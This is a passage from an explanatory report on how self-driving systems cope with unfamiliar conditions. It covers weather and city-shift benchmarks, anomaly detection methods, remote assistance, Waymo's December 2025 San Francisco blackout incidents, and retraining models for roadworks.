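If these losses simply added up, an urban road at night would cost 62%. If each change removed 31% of whatever performance remained, the loss would be

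1 − 0.69 × 0.69 = 52%

The two changes together caused a measured loss of 28.6%, slightly less than either change alone. These averages may not cover the same models in every condition, but one model that used features from BLIP-2, a pretrained vision-language model, shows a similar pattern by itself. It completed 60.6% of urban tests by day and 84.8% at night. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lights may bring out useful edges. Other combinations caused much larger losses, such as 81% for a change from spring to summer together with a change from day to night.

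Testing one factor at a time therefore can't predict how a model will handle the example street on a wet night. Testing every combination isn't practical, because even Mallak and Maalouf's coarse categories give 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations, not counting roadworks.

Pretrained features helped here too. Mallak and Maalouf froze the encoder during driving training and trained only a small network on top of it. A similar network without a pretrained encoder fell from 100% in familiar conditions to 63% after one change and 49% after three. With features from DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2, the network scored 86% after one change and 85% after three. BLIP-2 did slightly better but took more than two seconds per image, which is far too slow to steer a car.

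Adding rural night drives to the BLIP-2 model's training data raised its score on daytime urban roads from 60.6% to 70.1%, even though the data still included no urban drives. More varied training data can apparently help a model in conditions the data does not include.

### The same road with a different look

Even a change from day to night in recorded data usually means different streets or traffic. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, built a benchmark called navdream to change only a scene's appearance. They write the probability of a scene as

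P(A, G) = P(A | G) P(G)

where A is its appearance and G its geometry, and then vary A while keeping G fixed. An image generator redrew 2,304 NAVSIM scenes in ten styles, including heavy snow, dusk, dust and motion blur. The road and the other vehicles stayed where they were, so the correct path did not change.

Wang and colleagues tested three camera-based planners on five of the styles, and the planners' scores fell by 5.8% to 10.1%. In one snowy scene, a planner that had followed the road in the original image planned a path into the kerb. The layout was the same, so the planner must have been relying on something about the original image's appearance.

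Training on the other five styles reduced the losses to between 3.1% and 5.3%. Replacing the encoder with a frozen DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, reduced them to between 0.7% and 1.0%, with no restyled images in training. The DINOv3 versions scored about as well as the originals on unaltered images.

The large encoder could account for some of this, so Wang and colleagues also compared a smaller DINOv3 with and without further training. The two versions scored the same on the original images. On the restyled ones, the frozen version's score fell by 2.2% and the further-trained version's by 7.5%. Driving training apparently made the second encoder depend on the look of the training scenes, the same kind of shortcut as a Boston-trained model's distance from the kerb.

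This is the strongest evidence in the section that freezing an encoder helps, but it covers a narrow problem. The images are synthetic, and the result depends on the generator preserving small details such as lane edges. None of the ten styles includes worn or spilled lane paint. On a separate set of difficult NAVSIM scenes, the three planners with DINOv3 scored only 30 to 47 out of 100. With a frozen encoder, the example street might look much the same to the planner at dusk as at noon, but the planner would still have to interpret the cones.

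### When the road and traffic are different

*Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2021) reported failures on unfamiliar road shapes in three models that use a vehicle's recent path and the positions of the lanes to predict where it will go. On familiar scenes from Pittsburgh and Miami, the predicted paths left the road in at most 2% of cases.

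Bahari and colleagues then bent the roads. They moved each lane point sideways by

y_new = y + f(x − b)

where x is the distance ahead, b is where the bend starts and f sets its shape: a single turn, two opposite turns or a series of ripples. They also slowed the car where necessary so that it could take the bend. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.7, gravity g and a bend radius R of 20 metres, the limit is √(μgR), or about 42 km/h.

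For each scene, the researchers searched for the bend that most disrupted the model's predicted path. They found one that sent the path off the road in 63% to 82% of scenes, depending on the model. A simple rule-based method that followed the lane centre had no such failures, so the bends were drivable. These figures come from worst-case bends, so they are not failure rates for ordinary roads. But the researchers also found similar streets on public maps of places such as New York, and the model they tested failed on some of those too. Further training on the bent roads cut the off-road rate by 30% to 40%.

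The new-city track of Shift & Drift extends this kind of test to whole drives. Canevaro and colleagues converted drone recordings into 1,182 scenarios: 490 in Sindelfingen, 206 in Stuttgart, 205 in Munich, 101 in Berlin and 180 in San Francisco. In each, a planner takes over a recorded vehicle for 15 seconds. Most of the planners had trained on nuPlan, a collection of drives in the US and Singapore that is also the source of NAVSIM. The benchmark uses no images, so unfamiliar buildings or light could not affect the planners.

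The table gives scores out of 100. Other vehicles followed their recorded paths, except in the last column, where they reacted to the planner's car.

| Planner | Familiar cities | Five new cities | Munich | San Francisco | New cities, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 48.1 | 57.0 | 77.8 | 50.0 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 40.3 | 49.4 |
| PLUTO (imitation with rules) | 92.9 | 36.7 | 45.6 | 59.5 | 63.0 |
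| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 37.5 | 21.5 | 36.8 | 49.4 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.9 | 72.6 | 57.6 | 86.5 | 70.3 |

Much of the loss came from cars that stopped or crept forward. CaRL and PDM-Closed both avoided at-fault collisions in 89% of scenarios, but CaRL made adequate progress in 91% and PDM-Closed in only 67%. The Diffusion Planner avoided at-fault collisions in 79%. In one scene, CaRL used the opposite lane to pass parked vehicles, a maneuver similar to what the example street requires, but most of the planners failed to do so.

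The recorded traffic made the test harder. A recorded car does not brake for a planner that has fallen behind the original driver, and PLUTO's score rose by 26 points when other vehicles could react. The new scenarios also contain far more pedestrians and cyclists than the familiar ones, and some take place in car parks or pedestrian areas. The results therefore reflect both unfamiliar places and more difficult traffic, and Canevaro and colleagues hope to separate the two effects in later work. They had already relaxed several scoring limits because the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 under the usual ones.

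In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three models trained by reinforcement learning in one CARLA town completed on average only 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8% of their tasks in four other towns, so CaRL's result does not show that reinforcement learning transfers well in general.

### What companies report from new cities

Companies report much better results on real roads. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports driving in 90 cities on three continents in 90 days, with one model and no retraining. A later announcement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan gives a total of more than 500 cities and describes the driving as "zero-shot".

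In that announcement, "zero-shot" means that Wayve did not fine-tune the model for the city before driving there, but the training data could still include the city. According to Simone Fabris's slides about the 90-city tour, Wayve had no training data from 14% of the cities, such as Varese in Italy, and a small amount from partners for another 47%. If the percentages refer to all 90 cities, about 13 were completely new to the model.

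These results do not contradict the benchmarks. The Boston-trained version of LAW had about two hours of driving data from one city, while Wayve's data comes from more than 70 countries. A new European city may contain little that is unfamiliar to a model trained on many others. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) accepts that large models can drive in cities similar enough to those in their training data, but argues that they need local recordings where traffic patterns are clearly different.

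Wayve's own expansion to the United States fits that view. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company collected 500 hours of US driving over eight weeks, after which its system performed almost as well there as in Britain. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the system later performed three times better in Germany, without fine-tuning, than it had when it first drove in the US. Training on both British and US data may well have helped. A threefold improvement would be impressive if it meant 1,500 kilometres between interventions instead of 500, but not if it meant 15 instead of 5.

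The number of cities where a system was tested doesn't show how far the car drove, which routes and conditions the company chose, or how often the driver took over. Takeovers are especially important because a supervising driver can prevent the failure that the test should measure, so a drive without a crash may be due to either the system or an attentive driver.

A perfect record over a short distance is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a car drove 100 kilometres in each of 90 cities, 9,000 kilometres in total, with no crashes or takeovers. If the true crash rate is λ per kilometre, the chance of driving that far without a crash is e^(−9,000λ). That chance is still about 5% if the car crashes once every 3,000 kilometres on average, so the record could not rule out a crash rate of about that size.

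Waymo, which intends to remove the driver, prepared for London differently. Waymo says trained local drivers first drove tens of thousands of miles there. The company used that driving to train its system in a simulated London, then began autonomous tests with specialists behind the wheel. This approach should produce evidence about London's junctions and road layouts that a brief visit could not. It does not prove that the system needed local data, since a cautious company might collect it anyway.

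None of the Wayve figures separates roadworks from ordinary streets, so a city would still count towards the total even if a supervised car handed control to its driver at the first cone on the example street.

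## Recognising an unfamiliar scene and responding safely

A driverless car has no supervising driver to take over in an unfamiliar scene, so it has to detect for itself that the scene is beyond its training, early enough to respond safely. The confidence scores from its neural networks are a poor guide, because a network can give an object outside its known classes as high a score as one it was trained to recognise.

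### Why a network can be confident and wrong

Suppose a classifier on the example street has three classes (car, pedestrian and cone) and the camera image includes a heap of rubble from the trench. The classifier computes a raw score z for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = e^z(k) / (e^z(car) + e^z(pedestrian) + e^z(cone))

If the scores for the rubble are 1 for car, 0 for pedestrian and 4 for cone, their exponentials are 2.7, 1 and 54.6, which add up to 58.3. The probability of "cone" is 54.6/58.3, or 94%.

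The probabilities have to add up to 100%, and "none of these" is not an option. "Cone" can therefore get the highest probability with a poor match, as long as the other two classes match even worse. Subtracting 10 from every score would make all three matches far worse but leave the probabilities unchanged, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Ordinary training does not correct this, because it never penalises the network for being confident about rubble.

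### Ways to detect novelty

The cheapest novelty detector uses the classifier's own confidence. Its score is

S = 1 − max p(k)

which is only 0.06 for the rubble. This needs no extra network, but it misses any unfamiliar object that the classifier confidently puts in a known class.

An energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

E = −ln(e^z(car) + e^z(pedestrian) + e^z(cone))

A higher energy means a less familiar input. E is −4.1 for the original scores and 5.9 after subtracting 10 from each. The energy takes almost no computation, but it also misses the rubble if the heap looks enough like a cone to produce a high raw score.

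Developers can also train M networks from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree:

D = (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

Here pₘ is the probability that network m gives to a class, and p̄ is the average over all the networks. Running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one. Monte Carlo dropout is a variant that needs only one network, which it runs several times with random parts switched off. Both methods miss errors that the networks share, and shared errors are likely when all the networks learned from the same driving data.

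A reconstruction detector redraws the image using what it has learned about familiar scenes, then compares the two versions pixel by pixel:

R = |x − x̂|

where x is the original pixel and x̂ the redrawn one. If the network redraws the rubble as plain road, the difference reveals it. This requires a second network that generates images, and Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, call the computing cost of such methods prohibitive. Grey rubble on grey asphalt could escape detection because the two versions would look alike, while a familiar but intricate object could set off a false alarm.

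Developers can also train the classifier on pictures of objects outside its known classes, rewarding it for spreading its probability evenly across those classes. This method, called maximised entropy, adds no computation while the car is driving, but the classifier may still be confident about objects unlike those in the extra pictures.

### Results on road-anomaly benchmarks

Most benchmarks set each detector's threshold so that the detector flags 95% of the pixels belonging to odd objects. They report the false-alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary pixels the detector also flags. A detector that flagged pixels at random would have a false-alarm rate of 95%.

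*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) has two tests of this kind. Its anomaly track has 100 street photographs with animals, unknown vehicles and other odd objects anywhere in the picture. Its obstacle track has 327 photographs of things lying on the road, such as tree stumps and stuffed toys, and counts only pixels within the road area. The table gives false-alarm rates in per cent. The last three rows come from a comparison by Mu and colleagues.

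| Detector | Method | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | Confidence | 72.0 | 16.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Disagreement | 69.5 | 50.6 |
| Ensemble | Disagreement | 91.1 | 77.2 |
| Image resynthesis | Reconstruction | 25.9 | 4.7 |
| Maximised entropy | Training on unrelated objects | 15.0 | 0.8 |
| PEBAL (2022) | Energy, with extra training | 40.8 | 12.7 |
| UNO (2024) | Several scores combined | 1.98 | 0.20 |
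| LARAD (2026) | Confidence, refined by an added network | 2.51 | 0.07 |

The ensemble was barely better than chance on the anomaly track, so disagreement between its models is a weak signal here despite the computation it requires. Recent detectors are far better. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a rate of 2.89% on the anomaly track without retraining the underlying network. But even 2.5% of a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image is about 26,000 pixels, roughly the area of a square 160 pixels wide.

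A low rate on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. *OoDDINO* (2025) lists a rate of 1.5% for PEBAL on Fishyscapes Static, which uses synthetic anomalies, compared with the table's 40.8% on real photographs. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, LARAD had a rate of 11.6%, while a detector called PixOOD had 0.5% there but 54.3% on the anomaly track. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weaker result to the very small, isolated obstacles in Lost & Found, which are harder for LARAD to detect because it relies on surrounding layout.

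Counting pixels can also hide missed objects, because one large object nearby covers more pixels than many small ones further away. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* also counts whole objects, using a separate threshold. When a hit required a match of more than half, maximised entropy missed 177 of the 388 obstacles and image resynthesis missed 334. The object count is the more relevant measure because planning requires detecting each obstacle.

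The test conditions are also fairly easy. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* left 85 pictures of night scenes and extreme weather out of its main results because they differed too much from the training data. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for covering too little bad weather and too few kinds of driving scene. Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) collected 52 real scenes for *DriveOSS* in conditions that included night, rain and snow, and found that unseen objects remain a major challenge for 3D perception.

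### Asking a model about the scene

None of these detectors explains what is unusual about a scene, but a vision-language model can, at least when someone has written a question that covers it. *ContextVLM*, by Sural, Naren and Rajkumar, uses 24 yes/no questions about driving conditions, such as whether it is night, whether lane markings are visible and whether the car is in a construction zone. The model answers every question for each camera image, and other parts of the system can use the answers, for instance by relying more on lidar in the dark.

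A small model, ViLT, answered 93.0% of questions correctly on 1,467 hand-labelled images, with no training on the task. LLaVA, a model about 150 times larger, scored 90.7%. Judging by the published precision and recall, the correct answer was "yes" for roughly a quarter of the questions, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored about 74%. Further training on a few hundred examples raised ViLT's accuracy above 95%.

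On the researchers' test car, ViLT took 10.5 milliseconds per question, or about a quarter of a second for all 24. On a laptop processor, LLaVA took 27 seconds even when it received all the questions together.

ViLT sometimes mistook pedestrian crossings and other paint for lane markings. It correctly judged whether it was daytime in only 41% of images from rainy daytime and dusk footage, and was right about rain in 69% of images from rain and snow at night. The fixed list of questions is a more basic limitation. ContextVLM could correctly report a construction zone on the example street, but none of the questions covers which side of the cones is open.

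Larger models can answer open questions but are hard to run fast enough for a moving car. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, compressed a model with about seven billion parameters until it could check the scene once or twice a second. Each check took about 500 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. The compression method mattered a great deal, since one method cut the share of hazards detected to 10.6%.

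### Odd objects and odd arrangements

A sofa on a motorway looks unlike anything in ordinary training images. A traffic light being carried on a lorry looks like any other traffic light. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, define a semantic anomaly as a scene in which familiar objects stand in a relationship that the context does not allow. In symbols, a scene is anomalous if

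R(oᵢ, oⱼ) ∉ C

for some pair of objects oᵢ and oⱼ, where R is their relationship and C the set of relationships that are normal on a road.

Such anomalies are harder to detect because each part of the image can be familiar and look normal on its own. The classifier correctly identifies the traffic light with high confidence, so neither the softmax score nor the energy score flags it. The detector has to check the relationships between objects instead, and a scene with 20 objects has 190 pairs. Whether a relationship is normal may also depend on a third object or on local traffic rules.

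Training data can make the problem worse. Developers often create anomalies for training by pasting objects from unrelated photographs into street scenes, and Mu and colleagues argue that this teaches detectors to look for unusual texture. They instead moved objects already in street images, such as bins, onto the road. Adding more than 6,000 of these images raised LARAD's average precision on the RoadAnomaly benchmark from 92.1 to 94.1 out of 100. The gain is modest, and the benchmark does not test odd arrangements separately.

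The method also treats an object's position as the anomaly, which is too simple for roadworks. Mu and colleagues give a traffic cone in a driving lane as an example of a hazard, but on the example street, the crew put the cones in the lane to direct traffic. A detector that flagged them would correctly identify the scene as unusual, but it would give the planner no indication that the cones mark the way through.

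Brusnicki and colleagues asked more than 30 vision-language models whether real traffic scenes were anomalous. GPT-5 detected 77% of the anomalous scenes and took 29 seconds per image. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 70% in 25 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 350 metres. An earlier Gemini model detected 90% instead of 62% when it first described the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather, but this required five queries per image.

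Training a small open model on labelled scenes raised its detection rate from 48% to 91% and cut its time to 0.08 seconds. The training and test images came from the same collection, and a Gemini model drafted the labels before people corrected them. The result therefore shows that a small model can learn the task quickly, but not that it would recognise kinds of anomaly missing from that collection.

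### Noticing, judging and acting

To handle an unfamiliar scene deliberately, a system has to notice that something is unusual, judge what it means for driving, and act on that judgement. The chance of completing all three is

P(notice) × P(judge correctly | notice) × P(act correctly | judge correctly)

With chances of 95%, 80% and 90%, for example, the product is 68%. Improving the detector to 100% would raise it only to 72%.

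In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) tested judgement separately from action. A car should drive past a stop sign printed on a billboard but stop for a charged fire hose lying across its lane, even though both scenes are unusual. Their monitor uses the early part of a video to predict whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait, then compares that prediction with what the car did.

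On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor caught 77% of wrong actions, compared with 54% for the same model when it judged the whole video in one step. The monitor also wrongly flagged 12% of correct actions, compared with 7% for the one-step method. Once it had predicted an action, it made one mistake in 181 cases when comparing that action with the car's motion. Predicting the action was much harder. In a preliminary test, the best of eight models chose exactly the right action on only 31 of 72 clips.

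In a version that used hand-marked decision times, the monitor detected 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. Failing to react is usually more dangerous. The median delay was 47 seconds on a data-centre processor, so the method is better suited to reviewing recorded drives than to stopping a car.

On real roads too, a self-driving system can recognise a hazard and still fail to respond safely. One recall followed a case in which a robotaxi detected floodwater and kept going, much as TransFuser++ did at a blocked road in simulation.

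A remote worker misjudged a scene for a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the empty car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, then sent the worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hit. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, but the Waymo car had been the first vehicle to stop and might have stayed there if the worker had answered correctly.

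### Slowing, stopping, pulling over and asking for help

The mildest fallback is to slow down, which gives the sensors and the planner more time. Braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is speed and a is deceleration. At a moderate 3 metres per second squared, a car needs 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 8 metres from 25 km/h. Slowing down delays the trip and creates some risk from drivers behind who do not expect it.

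Stopping in the lane keeps the car from driving into something ahead, but it puts other people at some risk. Drivers behind may brake late or swerve into another lane. On the example street, a car that stopped beside the cones would block the only open lane for traffic in both directions, including ambulances.

Pulling over avoids this if there is space at the kerb and the car can still find it. The industry uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the safest state a car can reach when it cannot continue. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that several design their cars to reach such a state, typically at the side of the road, if they lose contact with remote workers. This assumes that the car can get off the road unaided, but whatever confused the planner may also prevent that.

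Remote workers can supply the judgement that the software lacks. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's workers do not watch the cars continuously or steer them. A car sends a request, a worker answers, and the car's software can accept or reject the advice. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The typical one-way connection delay was 150 milliseconds from US centres and 250 from centres abroad, which is short compared with the time a person needs to understand a scene. Tesla also lets its workers drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), according to the senator's office.

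All seven companies told the office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the Waymo car in Austin followed it. If the software can't determine whether a bus is loading children, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer to that question. None of the companies disclosed how often its cars request help, so outsiders can't calculate how many workers a fleet needs on an ordinary day or in an emergency.

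### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

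Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited for answers. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo product director testified that the causes were both the scale of the blackout and the system's caution at fully dark signals.

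Staffing based on an average day can fail when one event affects every car. Suppose 70 workers each take 30 seconds per request, so that together they answer 140 a minute. If each of the 829 cars that Waymo had in the affected area that day asks for help once an hour, about 14 requests arrive per minute and hardly any car waits in a queue. If each car instead needs an answer after every two minutes of driving, the workers can answer each car only once every 5.9 minutes, so a car spends two minutes driving and nearly four waiting. The request rates and answering time are invented, and the figure of 70 workers dates from two months later.

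Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it by hand. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and others unrelated to dark signals, so it overstates the number of cars stuck waiting for confirmation.

Even a small share of such stops can do serious harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Seven incidents involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The city says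 its records probably miss many incidents, but it also says it can't cleanly separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

The backlog also affected emergency dispatchers trying to clear the streets, who made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to remove the cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Most of the reported incidents occurred between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Ending new rides did not clear the cars already in the road, and some of them blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggests that staff may need to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if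 the remote-assistance system treats each car separately.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right, since the cars generally recognised dark signals and had a correct rule for them. But the software sent more requests for confirmation than the staff could handle, so the design of the cars and the size of the workforce can't be judged separately.

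At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and agreed that it relied too much on first responders to move its cars, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo now has alerts for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can mark a blackout area so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This should help in another power cut, but it also removes a human check at some junctions. An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as signals, and a map of the blackout would not show which streets were passable. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake.

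## Training another special-purpose model

A remote worker can guide a stuck robotaxi past a row of cones, but the next car to reach them may get stuck too. To prevent this, engineers usually collect examples of the scene and train a model on them. They may build a new special-purpose model for one kind of scene or task, or update a network already in the car.

### From a failure to a software release

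Suppose a robotaxi stops at the first cone on the example street and stays there. An engineer replays the car's recording to find which part of the system failed. The engineer then needs labelled images of cones if perception missed half of them, or recordings of people driving across the centre line if the planner produced no path across it.

The engineer then searches the fleet's logs for similar scenes. Nobody can watch every hour of video, so a crude detector can first flag anything resembling the scene, and people then discard the false matches. A company can also run its software in shadow mode, where the software plans a path while a person drives, and save the moments when the planned path differs from the driver's. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, credit Tesla with this idea but say that the literature gives no details of it.

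After people label the scenes, engineers train a separate model on them or fine-tune an existing one, which means continuing its training from its current weights. They connect the model to the planner, for instance by turning its output into a boundary that the path may not cross. Then they retest the system on the scene that failed, on similar scenes held back from training, and on many ordinary drives to check that the change hasn't made the system worse elsewhere. If the results are good, the company releases the new software to its fleet.

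### What training on ROADWork added

Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024), in *ROADWork Dataset*, carried out much of this cycle in public at Carnegie Mellon University. They started with little data, since nuScenes includes only 19 drives with work zones. They photographed 2,338 scenes in Pittsburgh. To find more, they ran two detectors over a public collection of road-inspection videos, with the confidence threshold set low, at 25%, so that they would miss few work zones, and then picked 5,078 images by hand. The finished dataset covers 18 US cities and includes outlines of 15 kinds of object, such as cones, barriers, workers and arrow boards, as well as written descriptions and the recording cars' paths.

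Ghosh and colleagues compared models with and without training on this data. The general object detectors were Detic and OpenSeeD, which search an image for whatever objects a user names. Average precision is scored out of 100 and falls when a detector misses objects, reports false ones or outlines them badly. SPICE, also scored out of 100, measures how closely the objects and relationships in a generated description match those in a human-written one.

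| Task | Measure | Without ROADWork labels | With ROADWork labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and outline work-zone objects | Average precision | 2.9 and 4.2 | 29.9 |
| The same, with signs divided by type | Average precision | 1.0 and 1.1 | 17.6 |
| Describe the work zone | SPICE | 9.9 | 42.7 |
| Predict the path | Share of points within 0.5° | 67.2% | 75.3% |

Detection improved a lot, though a score of 29.9 means that many objects are still missed or badly outlined. The comparison also understates how much the general detectors could find. A correct outline of a vertical panel doesn't count if the detector labels the panel a pole, and wrong names seem to explain much of the general detectors' low scores. Ghosh and colleagues used Detic's outlines to speed up their own labelling, but discarded its object names because so many were wrong.

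The gain in path prediction is smaller but closer to what a car needs. An error of half a degree is about 17 centimetres sideways at a distance of 20 metres. Both versions of the path model were trained on ROADWork paths, but only one used a network trained to outline work-zone objects, so the eight-point difference between them measures what the outlines added. Both goal and path prediction failed in heavily blocked work zones, where a specialist model would be most useful. The test was also open-loop, meaning that the predicted paths were not used to steer a car.

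*WorkDrive*, a more recent paper, tested general vision-language models zero-shot on the same dataset and counted how often their planned paths ran into obstacles in the image. GPT-5.2 had a collision rate of 17.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 21.6%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, started at 19.0%. Fine-tuning it on recorded paths reduced the rate to 14.7%, and training it to give a reason and name a manoeuvre before planning a path reduced it to 11.5%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between the named manoeuvre and the path reduced it to 7.0%.

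Some of that improvement may come from practice with the answer format. The models had to write their paths as pixel coordinates. The fine-tuned model had done this thousands of times, while the others had probably done it rarely. But the format can't explain the fall from 14.7% to 7.0%, because all the fine-tuned versions had learned it.

### Whether the gain reaches new cities

Work-zone equipment looks different from city to city. Ghosh and colleagues found that average precision on a test covering all their cities rose by 7.4 points as they added labelled images from more cities to the training set. They then trained a detector with labels from only one city and used existing methods to adapt it to the others with unlabelled images. On those other cities, it scored 5.4 points lower for cones, 13.8 lower for barricades and 20.7 lower for vertical panels than a detector trained with labels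 from all the cities.

A model specialised for work zones can therefore suffer from the same distribution shift as the system it is meant to fix. Labelling images from every new city would close much of the gap, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that more than 500 cities have over a million inhabitants. Their US-trained detector still found work zones in Europe and Asia when they searched Mapillary, a worldwide collection of street images. It found 558 work-zone images there, compared with 125 for Detic, and a larger share of its finds were correct.

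*WorkDrive* does not show whether better planning also carries over to new cities, because its training and test sets both include clips from every city. *WZPlanner* tested this in simulation by training a network on work zones in two CARLA towns, then having it draw lanes, work-zone boundaries and paths in four others. In the new towns, F1 fell from 92.6 to 44.7 out of 100 overall, and from 71.5 to 17.4 for work-zone boundaries. A prediction counted as correct if it lay within half a metre of the true line on average, so the network drew few boundaries accurately enough to guide a car through a narrow lane.

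The fall may be so steep because two simulated towns offer little variety. In a test on real roads, the network trained further on three work-zone scenarios and scored 84.0 on a fourth, but its score for work-zone boundaries was only 50.9.

### Fine-tuning a lane-keeping model for bad weather

Retraining a model can also improve it in scenes other than those that prompted the retraining. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested how image distortions affect driver-assistance models and used the distortions to retrain them. They ran DAVE-2, a small network that steers and sets the speed, on two new simulated roads with noise, blur, black patches and other effects added to the camera image. A rule-based controller with access to the true route calculated the correct action at each moment. They then trained the network on this new data for one pass.

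After the repair, DAVE-2 completed 57% of its test roads in simulated fog, up from 14%. Its success rate rose from 42% to 78% in rain and from 35% to 78% in snow, and it improved in all seven kinds of altered weather or light. In clear conditions, the rate also rose, from 64% to 78%. A second network, which labels each pixel of an image, also improved in clear and bad weather.

However, DAVE-2's steering became less steady. In clear conditions, a measure of its movement within the lane rose from 2.32% to 5.20%. Part of that rise may be because Lambertenghi and colleagues included only completed roads, and the retrained model completed more of the difficult ones.

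The experiment also had no version trained on the same new roads without distortions, so the extra driving practice may explain some of the improvement, particularly in clear weather. The distortions included simple fog and snow effects, so neither fog nor snow was wholly new at test time. Still, one round of retraining that required few resources helped in several conditions, which is evidence against the assumption that every kind of scene needs its own fix.

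### How many kinds of scene would need a repair

How much a company can achieve by fixing failures one at a time depends on how often its cars meet each kind of scene. Nobody has published a full list of road scenes with their frequencies, and simulators are a poor substitute. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) notes that models fitted to ordinary traffic drastically underestimate the probability of rare, dangerous situations.

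Suppose there are 10,000 types of unusual scene, and the frequency of each is proportional to 1/rank. The second commonest type then occurs half as often as the commonest, and the hundredth a hundredth as often. The k commonest types make up

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000)

of all encounters with unusual scenes. That comes to 53% for the 100 commonest types and 76% for the 1,000 commonest. If a car comes across an unusual scene every 100 km on average, perfect models for the first 100 types would leave one uncovered scene every 213 km. Building another 900 models would increase the distance only to 425 km.

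If the frequency instead falls off as 1/rank², the 100 most common types make up 99.4% of encounters, and a car with models for all of them would drive about 16,700 km between uncovered scenes. Under this law, fixing failures one at a time works very well. The figures for both laws are illustrative, and real roads may not follow either law.

Koopman has long argued that real roads are closer to the unfavourable case. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that if surprises follow a heavy-tailed (or long-tailed) distribution, a "drive/fail/fix" process might never reach acceptable safety. With such a distribution, each repair removes a smaller share of the risk than the one before, so progress levels off.

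Koopman adds in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a scene can be new even if everything in it is familiar. A person with a hand on a fixed stop sign is probably waiting to cross, so the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a road worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car must wait until the worker turns it to "slow". A training set can include plenty of people, poles and stop signs without including both of these arrangements. He accepts that a company only has to cover enough scenes to make the remaining risk tolerable, but thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

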